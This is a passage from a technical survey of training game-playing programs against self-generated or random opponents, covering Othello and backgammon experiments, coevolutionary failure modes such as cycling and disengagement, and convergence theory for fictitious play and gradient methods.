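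The evolved opponents may not be typical of strong players, because they come from a search for high scores against random strategies. Replacing random opponents with evolved ones changed the Othello profiles by at most about 1.5 points where both were available, but no such comparison was possible for the strongest bins.

A well-known handcrafted Othello player shows that selecting by average score can discard players that do well against strong opponents. It averages only 78.7% against random strategies, less than any of the five methods, but it overtakes the one-population hybrid at an opponent strength of about 70%. It also does better against the strongest opponents than against slightly weaker ones. Evolution against random opponents could have produced this player, which is a weighted piece counter like the evolved ones, but would probably have discarded it for its low average.

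A profile still doesn't measure the worst case. It sorts opponents by how well they do against random strategies, so an opponent that is poor in general but exploits one weakness ends up in a middle bin, where its effect is hard to see among hundreds of harmless opponents.

### Why mixing helped

Adding random opponents improved coevolution on both measures, with one population and with two. The better average is unsurprising, because half of a hybrid's training games directly measure it. The better tournament score is harder to explain, since the random opponents were much weaker than the players in the tournament. Jaśkowski and colleagues call the effect puzzling and only conjecture that random opponents prevent forgetting, in which a population loses the ability to beat opponents it no longer meets. Matches between late players and earlier members of their own population could test this,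 but neither Othello study reports any. A simpler possible explanation is that 50 related strategies play too much alike, so any unfamiliar opponents would help.

Chong and colleagues also tried a mixture and found no benefit. They gave results against random opponents 25%, 50% or 75% of the weight and results within the population the rest. In Othello, the average result against random strategies was higher when random opponents had more weight. This doesn't contradict the later finding, because their 10,000 random opponents left little sampling error for games within the population to compensate for. They also measured only that average, which would not have shown a gain against strong opponents.

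In the prisoner's dilemma, mixing within one population raised even the average score above that of random opponents alone. The follow-up study used a version in which two players choose among nine levels of cooperation for 150 rounds, and whoever has more points at the end wins the match. Against random strategies, the one-population hybrid won 98.3% of the available points, random sampling 96.8% and the two-population hybrid 95.6%. Plain coevolution won 92.6% with one population and 90.9% with two. Random sampling probably fell behind the one-population hybrid because its training signal fades as players improve. A player that wins 97% of its matches loses only one or two of the 50 it plays per generation, so luck largely determines which of the best players survive. Against the strongest opponents, random sampling scored 17 to 26 points less than the other four methods.

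### Beyond 64 weights

Two training methods can produce players that have the same average score against random opponents but are very unequal in direct matches. Jaśkowski, Szubert and Liskowski (2014), in *Multi-Criteria Comparison of Coevolution and Temporal Difference Learning on Othello*, compared the one-population hybrid with temporal difference learning, a form of self-play. After each move, temporal difference learning adjusts the weights to bring the player's estimate of its winning chances closer to its estimate one move later. The researchers tuned each method for the best average against random strategies, then used it to train weighted piece counters for 2,000,000 games. The hybrid averaged 87.0% and self-play 87.3%, a difference within the range of chance, but self-play took 78.8% of the points in direct matches. The hybrid did better against opponents below a strength of about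 50%, and self-play did better against those above it. The typical random strategy lies near that point, so these differences cancel out in the average.

That comparison shows that two players with the same average result against random strategies can differ greatly in strength. It doesn't show that self-generated opponents are better, because the learning method changed along with the opponents.

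The choice of opponent matters even more for larger players. In *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013) trained n-tuple networks, which look up values for combinations of squares instead of single squares. Their largest network had 12 tables, each covering the 729 possible states of six squares, or 8,748 numbers in total. The fixed opponent was the handcrafted player, which made a random move 10% of the time, rather than a sample of random strategies.

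Evolution against this opponent combined with temporal difference learning scored best against it, averaging about 80%. One of these players reached 87.1% and took first place in an online Othello league that ranked entries by their results against the same handcrafted player. Coevolution combined with temporal difference learning scored only 65–70% against that player, but it won the tournament between the methods and scored roughly 5 to 10 points more than the fixed-opponent combination against 14 of the league's best entries. Without temporal difference learning, evolution against the fixed opponent did about as well as the coevolutionary combination against the handcrafted player but won only around 10% of its tournament games, so random moves evidently didn't make one opponent a good substitute for many.

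Coevolution on its own also failed with the largest network, improving by only a few points over 3,000,000 games. Szubert and colleagues blame the random mutations, which work poorly when there are thousands of numbers to adjust. Evolution against the fixed opponent had similar trouble. *Coevolutionary CMA-ES for Knowledge-Free Learning of Game Position Evaluation* (2016) supports their explanation. It describes coevolution with a more powerful optimizer, which learned faster, coped better with large networks and produced the strongest published Othello player up to then among those that look one move ahead. So the poor results of plain coevolution in these studies are partly due to a weak search method, not only to the choice of opponents.

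Reducing cycling can also improve coevolution, as an alternative to using random opponents. In *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues (2013) identify cycling as a main reason coevolution tends to produce mediocre players. They designed an algorithm that reduces cycling in zero-sum games and used it to evolve extremely strong weighted piece counters for Othello.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one game and from players that look only one move ahead. The methods ranked differently by average result in Othello than in the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, training against random opponents alone left players weak against the strongest opposition, and adding random opponents to coevolution raised the average result.

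### Choosing the opponents

If the opponents a strategy will meet in use come from a known distribution and do not adapt, and only the average result matters, training on samples from that distribution is the right choice. Uniformly random strategies are enough if the real opponents are similarly varied and mostly mediocre, as long as the leading candidates' scores still differ by more than the sampling error.

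A rough calculation from the Othello results suggests that the one-population hybrid is a better choice than random sampling when trained players make up more than about a third of the opponents and random players make up the rest. Random sampling scored 2.8 points higher than the hybrid against random strategies, but the hybrid scored 5.5 points higher against players from the other three methods (54.5% to 49.0%). The two-population hybrid matched random sampling in average score and did better in the tournament, so the main reason to prefer random sampling in that experiment is that it is simpler.

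Fixed opponents can also be sampled non-uniformly. *Shaping fitness function for evolutionary learning of game strategies* (2013) describes a method that adjusts how often opponents of each strength appear. In Othello, it produced better players than either unbiased random sampling or a coevolving population. This method is worth trying before switching to opponents that change during training, though it requires opponents whose strength is already known.

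Random opponents, or a fixed collection of attacks on a language model, are not enough if opponents can adapt or if one serious loss is unacceptable. A high average score is compatible with almost any worst case, because a weakness that one random opponent in 100,000 can exploit lowers the average by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. A run that draws 10,000 random opponents has a 90% chance of never encountering that weakness. Finding it requires training an opponent to beat this particular strategy.

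## How training against self-generated opponents goes wrong

Training against self-generated opponents works only if better players tend to score higher. This often stops being true, and the scores may not show it because they measure success only against the current opponents. The table lists the main failures, several of which can occur in the same run.

| Failure | Cause | What a developer can see |
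|---|---|---|
| Cycling | Each strategy loses to another, and the chain leads back to the start | Wins over every predecessor, while old strategies keep coming back |
| Forgetting | Current opponents no longer test an ability, so it decays | Losses in rematches with opponents the player used to beat |
| Disengagement | One side wins nearly every contest | Average scores near 0% or 100% |
| Over-specialization | Contests reward one ability at the expense of others | Good results against current opponents, poor ones against unfamiliar ones |
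| Mediocre stable state | Weak players stop exposing each other's weaknesses | Even results and little change |
| Drift | Comparisons use too few games, so luck decides them | Frequent replacements without improvement |

### Losing the training signal

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, demonstrated several of these failures with games that compare numbers. In the simplest game, a strategy is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. The algorithm receives only the contest results, but an observer can see exactly how good each strategy is.

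Noble's university lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II* describes two populations of 25 playing this game. Both populations rose to the maximum when each individual met 15 opponents from the other population, but they kept disengaging when each met only one.

The number of opponents affects how reliably selection favors the better strategy. Suppose the opponents are spread evenly from 51 to 60. If a tie counts as half a win, a strategy of 57 scores 65% on average and a strategy of 54 scores 35%. Yet 57 gets the higher score only 48% of the time when each faces one random opponent, compared with about 96% when each faces 15. With only one opponent each, one population can easily get ahead by luck. Once its lowest number is above the other population's highest, it wins every contest. Everyone within a population then has the same score, so parents are in effect chosen at random.

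Without selection, only mutation changes the population, and it usually makes good strategies worse. In the version of the game in *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a strategy is a string of 100 bits and its number is the count of 1s. Each bit has a 3% chance of mutating per generation, and a mutated bit becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. A strategy with 80 ones therefore loses an average of 1.2 and gains 0.3 per generation, and an unselected population drifts back towards an average of 50 ones.

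Disengagement is most likely when one side has the easier task. Cartlidge gave one population, the "parasites", an advantage by giving each of their mutated bits a 75% chance of becoming 1, so that they drifted towards 75 ones instead of 50. In a typical run, the populations disengaged at about generation 150, re-engaged 25 generations later and disengaged again at about generation 250. With a bias of 90%, they disengaged within 50 generations and did not re-engage.

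In *Learning lessons from the common cold*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2002) found the same pattern with a different advantage. Their parasites had two or three strings of bits, and a position counted as a 1 if any of the strings had a 1 there. Parasites with two strings drift towards 75, and in a typical run they were disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450. Parasites with three strings drift towards 87.5 and disengaged immediately and permanently. In both studies, populations could re-engage by chance when the levels they drifted towards were 25 points apart, but they did not when the gap was 37.5 or 40 points.

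Selection helps cause this. When the parasites win nearly every contest, hosts can be compared only by their results against the parasites that sometimes lose. But those parasites have the lowest scores and leave the fewest offspring, so the remaining signal disappears from the population.

Disengagement can also start on one side only. In Cartlidge's example, a population of sorting networks coevolves with lists that test them. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. Once every network sorts every list, all the lists score equally badly and start to change at random. They are likely to become easier, which lets faulty networks pass. The networks can then lose the ability to sort difficult lists because they are no longer tested on any.

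The numbers in these runs repeatedly rise and fall even though the game is transitive, since a higher number always beats a lower one. So repeated rises and falls don't prove that a game is intransitive.

### Winning on the wrong dimension

In Watson and Pollack's other two games, a strategy is a list of ten numbers, and the ideal strategy has the maximum value, 10, in every position. Each contest depends on only one position.

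One version of the game compares two strategies only in the position where they differ most. A strategy with a 5 in all ten positions then loses to one with a single 8 and nine 3s, because the largest difference is the 3 points between 8 and 5. It loses even though its total is higher, at 50 points to 35. According to Noble, populations playing this game specialized in a few positions at a time and never produced a true generalist.

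The same rule also creates loops, even with only three numbers. (8, 3, 3) beats (5, 5, 5) on the first number, and (6, 6, 1) beats (8, 3, 3) on the second, while the totals fall from 15 to 14 to 13. But (5, 5, 5) beats (6, 6, 1) on the third number, so the next step can lead back to the start. This can't happen with two numbers, because the strategy that is ahead by more in one position than it is behind in the other also has the higher total. Over-specialization therefore needs a game with several separate abilities, as most interesting games have. The later Guess Who strategies, which beat their predecessors but did worse against optimal play, are an example from a real game.

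The other version compares strategies in the position where they are most similar. With two numbers, the rule is:

- if |x₁ − x₂| < |y₁ − y₂|, the strategy with the higher x wins;
- if |y₁ − y₂| < |x₁ − x₂|, the strategy with the higher y wins.

Suppose training starts from (7, 6). The strategy (4, 7) beats it, because their second numbers are closer and 7 is higher than 6. Then (5, 5) beats (4, 7) on the first number, and (7, 6) beats (5, 5) on the second. Each strategy beats the one before it, but the sum of the two numbers goes from 13 to 11 to 10 and back to 13.

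### When loops stop progress and when they don't

Funes and Pujals (2005), in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, proved that this rule need not trap training in a cycle, although it looks certain to. They studied a single strategy made of two numbers. The algorithm takes a random step of length at most 1, in any direction, and keeps the new strategy if it beats the current one, much as iterative tuning does. Whether this makes progress depends on the average of the accepted steps.

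Under the most-similar rule, a quarter of all directions raise both numbers, and steps in these directions always win. Another quarter raise one number a little and lower the other by more, and they win too. So half of the accepted steps reduce the total. Even so, the average accepted step raises each number by

(2/3) × (2 − √2) / π ≈ 0.12,

where 2/3 is the average length of a step. If the higher total always won, the average gain would be 0.30. In this game, then, intransitivity makes progress about 59% slower but doesn't stop it.

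Funes and Pujals also describe games with worse outcomes. If the accepted steps cancel out on average, the strategy wanders at random and keeps returning near its starting point. In a "deceiving" game, the average step points towards strategies that lose to the current one. The strategy then moves steadily in one direction and wins every comparison along the way, but its chance of losing to its early ancestors approaches 100%.

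Larger populations only partly help. An algorithm that generates many mutants and keeps the winner of a tournament among them can escape the deceiving game, because the tournament favors the largest group of winning directions. But neither this algorithm nor one that requires each new strategy to beat several of its predecessors can escape the random walk. Funes and Pujals consider the random walk rare because it requires a perfectly balanced game.

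Setting limits on the numbers can also keep the algorithm from settling on the best strategy. In a suitably shaped region, the most-similar game has a corner that beats every other point, but the algorithm never stays there. As it approaches the corner, most of the steps that would raise both numbers lead outside the region. Steps that trade a small gain in one number for a larger loss in the other are still available, and they move the strategy away again. Funes and Pujals suggest that smaller steps near the boundary might help.

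Noble reports that in the ten-number version, selection could push the numbers down. This is compatible with Funes and Pujals's proof of steady progress, which applies to numbers without an upper limit and mutations that are equally likely in every direction. Watson and Pollack's numbers have a maximum, and if they mutate like Cartlidge's bit strings, most mutations of a good strategy make it worse. Selection would then have far more opportunities to favor a bad trade than a real improvement.

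### Lucky challengers in backgammon

The better number always wins in the numbers games, but in backgammon the weaker player often wins through lucky rolls, so training has to separate skill from luck. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon learned backgammon by temporal difference learning in self-play and became one of the best players in the world. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) suspected that its success came less from the learning method than from the game itself and the use of an opponent that improves with the player. To test this, they replaced temporal difference learning with about the simplest method possible.

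Their player was a neural network with 197 inputs describing the board, 20 hidden units and one output that rated the position. For each roll of the dice, it rated every position it could reach and chose the one it rated highest. All 3,980 weights started at zero. In each generation, the program added random noise to the current champion's weights to create a challenger, which became the new champion if it won more than half the games between them.

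The players improved rapidly and then became mediocre. It may take hundreds of games to show which of two similar backgammon players is better, so a lucky novice often replaced a good champion after a short match. Pollack and Blair called this the Buster Douglas effect, after a boxer who held the world heavyweight title for nine months in 1990.

They made three changes. Games came in pairs with the same dice and the order of play reversed, so that identical players would always win one each. A challenger had to win three games out of four. And instead of replacing the champion, a successful challenger only moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards its own:

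champion ← 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger.

Pollack and Blair measured progress against PUBEVAL, a program Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Losses to PUBEVAL fell from 100% to about 67% by generation 20,000, but then performance began to falter again.

Challengers also succeeded more often as the champion improved, which Pollack and Blair had not expected. To find out why, they took the champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and played each against 1,000 random variants of itself at each of 11 distances. Variants of later champions won more games. A small change to a mature network leaves most of its moves the same, so the variant plays almost as well and needs little luck to win a short match, which is why frequent success was a sign of drift.

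Pollack and Blair responded by making the test stricter, requiring five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. A rough calculation, which ignores the pairing of games, shows how this affects a challenger that would win 45% of its games in the long run and one that would win 55%.

| Wins required | Chance that the weaker challenger passes | Chance that the stronger challenger passes |
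|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 24% | 39% |
| 5 of 6 | 7% | 16% |
| 7 of 8 | 2% | 6% |

The strictest test favors the better challenger by more than three to one, compared with 1.6 to one for the loosest, but it also rejects nearly all good challengers. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL.

The timing of the stricter tests was critical. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, repeated the run ten times with the same schedule and got only one competitive player. In the other nine runs, progress stalled because the test became harder before challengers were succeeding often enough. When they tightened the test only after the success rate had exceeded 15% over 1,000 generations, all ten runs produced competitive players, though none was quite as good as the original.

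The journal version also compares self-play with training against fixed opponents. The champion and the challenger both played a third network, and the weights changed only if the champion lost every game and the challenger won every game. Against the network from generation 1,000, learning was fast at first and slowed as wins became common. Against the one from generation 100,000, it started slowly and sped up as the chance of winning approached 50%. On average over four runs, using the current champion as the third player worked better than using any of the fixed networks, because it kept the chance of winning near 50% throughout. But two players that have stopped improving can also produce an even score.

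### A student who is also the teacher

Pollack and Blair explain such standstills by comparing training to a game between a teacher, who tries to expose the student's mistakes, and a student, who tries to avoid correction. The questions may become too easy if the teacher gains when the student does well, and too hard if the teacher gains only when the student fails. In self-play, the same program plays both roles, which should keep the questions at the right level but also makes collusion possible. Pollack and Blair describe a mediocre stable state as a Nash equilibrium of this learning game. Their human example is a student who answers every question correctly and rewards the teacher with good evaluations for not asking harder ones.

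Programs can collude without intending to. In the backgammon procedure, the champion changes only when a challenger beats it. Under the same rule in a game like tic-tac-toe or chess, a champion that steers every game towards a draw will survive, even if an opponent from outside the training could beat it easily. If draws are impossible, two players can still split their games by each making losing moves in half of them.

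Cartlidge gives the example of two chess populations whose members throw every game they play as Black. Everyone scores 50%, just as they might if everyone played well. But in a zero-sum game this arrangement should be fragile, because a player that won some games as Black would score above 50%. It can last only if the search rarely produces such a player, for instance because moderately better play as Black still isn't enough to win. Many mediocre stable states may therefore be failures of the search rather than true equilibria of the game.

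Pollack and Blair think backgammon resists collusion partly because it has no draws and because the dice lead the players into a wide range of positions, so neither can confine the game to a few familiar ones. But they argue that dice alone aren't enough. Monopoly also has dice, but an early advantage there tends to grow, whereas in backgammon a few rolls can reverse the position until late in the game.

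Pollack and Blair measured this reversibility by having their final network play itself. At each stage of play, they collected 100 positions and estimated the chance of winning from each by playing it out with 200 different sequences of dice. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85%. This makes it difficult for a player to lose on purpose by making a bad early move. The network can also learn from nearly every position, because the next move can still affect the result. The measurements support the claim that backgammon is reversible, but the idea that reversibility helped the network learn remains a conjecture, because Pollack and Blair did not run the same algorithm on a less reversible game.

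### Tesauro's reply

Pollack and Blair believed that their best players, which won about 45% against PUBEVAL, were roughly as good as Tesauro's 1992 networks, and concluded that temporal difference learning had not been essential to those networks' success. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, tested the comparison by playing the 1992 networks against PUBEVAL for 10,000 games each. The network with 20 hidden units, almost identical in design to Pollack and Blair's, won nearly 56%. Tesauro put the difference at 400 to 550 rating points, about the gap between an average human player and a world-class one. A network with 40 hidden units won 60%.

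Tesauro suspected that hill-climbing had found only a linear strategy, one that adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the board and ignores how the features combine. PUBEVAL consists of two linear formulas, so a network that used its hidden units properly should have beaten it. When Tesauro repeated the experiment, the best result was a 41% win rate against PUBEVAL. The weights were still very small when progress stopped, and a network with such small weights behaves almost like a linear formula.

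This reply undermines the conclusion about TD-Gammon but not the finding that such a crude method can learn backgammon at all, which Tesauro called surprising. It also offers another explanation for the plateau. The players may have stopped improving because random mutation of 3,980 weights couldn't find anything better, not because self-play had reached a mediocre stable state. Szubert and colleagues blamed the same weakness of random mutation for the failure of plain coevolution with large Othello networks. Both causes produce a similar plateau, and a simple way to distinguish them is to keep the opponents and change the learning method.

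### Robots that keep rediscovering the same tricks

*Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) gives the clearest example of cycling and forgetting. The predator had a camera. The prey was twice as fast but could sense objects only within a few centimeters and had blind spots behind it. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps. Two populations of 100 simulated robots evolved for 100 generations, and each robot faced the best opponents from the previous ten generations.

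In all ten runs, both sides alternated between two types of strategy. A predator that chases will usually catch prey that sits still near a wall. Fast-moving prey escapes the chaser, but a predator that waits for it to come close can catch it. Prey that sits still is safe from a waiting predator, but then chasing works again. In the run that Nolfi and Floreano examined most closely, the prey began moving fast in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. The predators first waited in generation 10, went back to chasing after 28 generations, and returned to waiting in generation 57.

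Averaged over the ten runs, performance against opponents from all generations did not improve. Good strategies appeared, but others that worked better against the current opponents replaced them before they could be refined. Competing against opponents from ten generations didn't prevent this, because the prey could go more than 20 generations without using one of its strategies.

Giving the prey a camera with a wide field of view made a large difference in Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, and both predator and prey then improved over the generations. The prey could now respond to a better predator by refining its escape, whereas before it could do little except switch strategies. Evolving the original robots in five different arenas also helped in some runs, probably because a sudden change of behavior had to work in all of them, but the average improvement was slight and ended after about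 20 generations.

Coevolution could also solve a problem that training against a fixed opponent could not. Nolfi and Floreano took the best prey coevolved in a more complex arena, with light sensors in place of cameras, and evolved new predators from scratch to catch it. In eight of ten attempts, even the best new predators caught it less than 15% of the time. The first generations almost never caught it, so there were too few differences in performance for selection to act on. The coevolved predators had started against easier prey, and in nine of ten runs the best of them caught the best prey at least 25% of the time.

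In the three simpler set-ups, however, robots evolved from scratch could soon beat even the best coevolved opponents, including those from runs with clear progress. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that some tasks may have no general strategy, in which case every strategy, however sophisticated, loses to some simple counter-strategy. On this view, cycling is the best available solution, because a population does best with simple strategies that a few mutations can turn into a counter to its current opponents.

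This argument holds for a population that can keep adapting, but less well for a single finished player. It also depends on whether the player can mix strategies, as safe play in rock-paper-scissors requires. Nolfi and Floreano did not test whether a robot that chose randomly between chasing and waiting would be similarly hard to exploit. Without such a mixture, stopping the training leaves the developer with the latest strategy in the cycle, which the next one beats.

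## What the mathematics says about cycling and convergence

Nolfi and Floreano's robots were still rediscovering old strategies when the runs ended, and no experiment can show whether a longer run would have settled down. Theorems can establish long-run behavior, at least for simple games and algorithms. They address three questions: whether the latest strategy approaches an equilibrium, whether the average of all the strategies so far approaches one, and whether training that finds an equilibrium stays there. The answers can differ for the same algorithm, so a claim that a method "converges" means little unless it is clear which kind of convergence is meant.

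### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. It changes iterated best response so that each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest one. If the opponent has played rock 30 times and paper 70 times, the player chooses the best move against a mixture of 30% rock and 70% paper. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the players' mixtures of past moves approach the set of Nash equilibria in every finite two-player zero-sum game.

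In weighted rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with rock and repeat their last move when two moves are tied. After the opening rock, they play paper 4 times, scissors 4 times, rock 8 times, paper 20 times, scissors 12 times, rock 16 times, and so on. The cycle never stops, but each run of paper is 16 rounds longer than the last, and each run of scissors or rock is 8 rounds longer. The shares of the three moves therefore approach the equilibrium mixture.

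| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11% | 44% | 44% | 0.44 |
| 49 | 18% | 49% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 121 | 21% | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 225 | 22% | 50% | 28% | 0.07 |

The latest strategy doesn't improve, because it is always a single move, with an exploitability of 1 or 2. A developer who wants the benefit of Robinson's theorem has to keep the old strategies and draw one at random for each game, as some population methods built on best responses do. Averaging the weights of successive neural networks is not a substitute, because the resulting network may play quite differently from any of the originals.

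In the table, exploitability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*t*, where *t* is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in every zero-sum game. Robinson's proof guarantees only a rate of *t*^(−1/(*m*+*n*−2)) for players with *m* and *n* moves. Under that bound, halving exploitability when each player has ten moves could take 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

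Fictitious play can converge more slowly than Karlin conjectured. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) constructs slower games, but the construction requires ties to be broken in the least helpful way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) avoids this requirement with a ten-move game that has no ties after the first round and converges at a rate of only *t*^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that no single power of *t* works for all games. For every whole number *k* ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (*k* + 1)² − 5 moves in which the error shrinks as *t*^(−1/*k*). With *k* = 4, the game has 20 moves, and reducing the error to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. These games are specially built, and Abernethy and colleagues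 note that a broad class of rock-paper-scissors games reaches Karlin's rate when both players start the same way and break ties the same way, but a developer can't assume that rate for an unfamiliar game.

Even the average may never settle on one strategy. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) describes a game in which one player has two moves and is equally safe playing the first with any probability between 25% and 75%. When a player's safe strategies fill a whole region like this and all of them use every move, the player's average keeps changing if it starts outside the region. This does not harm the worst-case result, but a developer who plans to end training when the mixture stops changing will never reach that point.

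### Gradual learning and permanent orbits

Fictitious play jumps from one pure strategy to another, which might seem to be why it cycles. The multiplicative-weights update changes a mixed strategy gradually. If *x*ᵢ is the probability of move *i*, and *v*ᵢ is what that move earns on average against the opponent's current strategy, the new probability is

*x*ᵢ e^(η*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ e^(η*v*ⱼ),

where η is the learning rate. For example, a player who uses each move a third of the time in the weighted game and meets an opponent playing rock would, with η = 0.1, raise paper to 37.8% and lower scissors to 28.0%.

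The averages of this method converge because each player's regret becomes small. Regret is how much more the player would have scored per round by playing the best single move throughout. When the two players' regrets are added, their actual scores cancel, since one's gain is the other's loss. This leaves the first player's best possible score against the second player's average strategy, minus the worst possible score for the first player's own average strategy. That difference equals the sum of the two averages' exploitabilities, which therefore goes to zero if both regrets do.

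*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a continuous-time version, in which the steps are infinitely small. Regret then falls as 1/*t* whatever the opponent does. With three moves and η = 1, it is at most ln 3 / *t*, or about 1.1/*t*. Yet in a two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium (one that uses every move), the current strategies cycle. From almost every starting point, they return arbitrarily close to where they began, infinitely often.

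The proof shows that the two players' total distance from the equilibrium never changes. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ *x*\*ᵢ ln(*x*\*ᵢ / *x*ᵢ), measures how far a player's current strategy *x* is from the equilibrium strategy *x*\*. In continuous time, with η = 1, this distance grows at a rate equal to what the current strategy earns minus what the equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. The current strategies' payoffs add up to zero because the game is zero-sum. The equilibrium strategies' payoffs also add up to zero, because all moves earn the same against an interior equilibrium strategy, so each player's equilibrium strategy earns the value of the game for that player. The total distance therefore grows at rate zero, and play that starts away from the equilibrium can never reach it.

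To show that play also comes back, Mertikopoulos and colleagues track the differences between the moves' accumulated payoffs. In these coordinates, a set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, and the constant distance keeps it bounded. A theorem of Henri Poincaré's then guarantees that play comes back. The result holds for a family of learning rules, and the two players can use different ones. If no equilibrium includes every move, the players gradually drop the moves that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. They settle down only if the game has a single equilibrium and it consists of pure strategies.

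A computer has to take steps of finite size, and that makes matters worse. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that with an interior equilibrium, the distance from it doesn't stay constant but tends to grow. The update formula shows why. In one step, a player's distance changes by

ln(Σᵢ *x*ᵢ e^(η*v*ᵢ)) − η Σᵢ *x*\*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the logarithm is at least η Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, the value at which the two players' changes would cancel out. The surplus is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the moves' payoffs. It disappears only when all the moves in use have the same payoff, as they do at the equilibrium.

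*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) showed that multiplicative weights with any constant step size moves play outward to the boundary of the strategy space, where some moves have almost no probability. In rock-paper-scissors, strategies near the boundary are highly exploitable. A smaller step size slows the outward movement but doesn't reverse it. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2019) proved that, for gradient descent with fixed steps in games with two moves per player, the average strategies converge to the equilibrium even though the current strategies move to the boundary.

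In AI training the game itself may change, for instance when a system generates harder tasks wherever the player is weak. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in a class of zero-sum games whose payoffs adapt to the players' behavior, the players and the game together still keep returning near their starting point, and average play approaches an equilibrium of the average game. Cycling can therefore persist even when the game changes, but the proof requires continuous time and payoffs that change by particular rules, so it doesn't cover every adaptive curriculum.

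### A spiral in two numbers

The same outward movement is easier to see in a game with one number per player. One player chooses *x* to make *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* small, and the other chooses *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is (0, 0). In gradient descent-ascent, each player takes a small step in the direction that would help most if the other stood still:

- *x* becomes *x* − η*y*;
- *y* becomes *y* + η*x*.

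Squaring and adding the new values gives (1 + η²)(*x*² + *y*²), because the cross terms cancel. With a step size of η = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps it is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times as large, so the distance itself is about 1.64 times as large. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and they move outwards because each step follows a straight line where the circle would curve inwards. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent diverges in this game from every starting point where neither player is at zero. The proof also covers the case where *x* and *y* are lists of numbers.

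Averaging the positions doesn't make this procedure converge. Since *x* changes by −η*y* at every step, the sum of all the *y* values is the total change in *x* divided by −η, and the sum of the *x* values is likewise proportional to the total change in *y*. After *T* steps, the average position's distance from the equilibrium is therefore the distance between the players' current and starting positions, divided by η*T*. Starting from (1, 0), the average of the first 100 positions is about 0.26 away from the equilibrium, but that of the first 1,000 is about 1.45 away, which is farther than the starting point. Averaging works only if play stays within bounds, which is automatic for probabilities but not for the weights of a neural network.

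Training can diverge or stay bounded depending on whether two models update at the same time or in turn. If *x* moves first and *y* then responds to the new *x*, the quantity *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* stays constant, so the players go round an ellipse. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating updates keep the strategies bounded in this type of game, with bounded total regret. The average strategies then approach the equilibrium at a rate of 1/*T*, while the current strategies still cycle.

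### Making the latest strategy converge

With optimistic updates, each player responds to a forecast of the opponent's next position. In the *xy* game, the first player replaces *y* with 2*y* − *y*′, where *y*′ is the opponent's previous value. This forecast is the current value plus the latest change. If it were always right, the squared distance from the equilibrium would shrink by a factor of 1 + η² at each step, rather than grow by that factor as it does under the ordinary update. The actual forecast works nearly as well. With η = 0.1, solving the equations shows that the distance after 100 steps is about 0.61 times the original, compared with 1.64 times for the ordinary update.

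Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the latest strategies converge under this rule in games of the form *x*ᵀ*Ay*, where each player's payoff is linear in its own numbers and those numbers can be any size. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that convergence is exponentially fast when the matrix *A* is square and has full rank. In ordinary games, the numbers must also be probabilities. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) extended the result to these games, using an optimistic version of multiplicative weights. For payoffs that curve in more complicated ways, *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proved convergence with a related look-ahead step, but only for problems that meet a condition called coherence, which training two large neural networks against each other may not meet.

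A different correction is to penalize each player for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. Suppose each player's payoff in the *xy* game is reduced by τ/2 times the squared distance between their number and a reference value. The penalty acts like friction. Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the resting point by (1 − ητ)² + η², which for η = 0.1 is less than 1 once τ exceeds about 0.05. With τ = 0.2, the squared distance falls by 3% per step.

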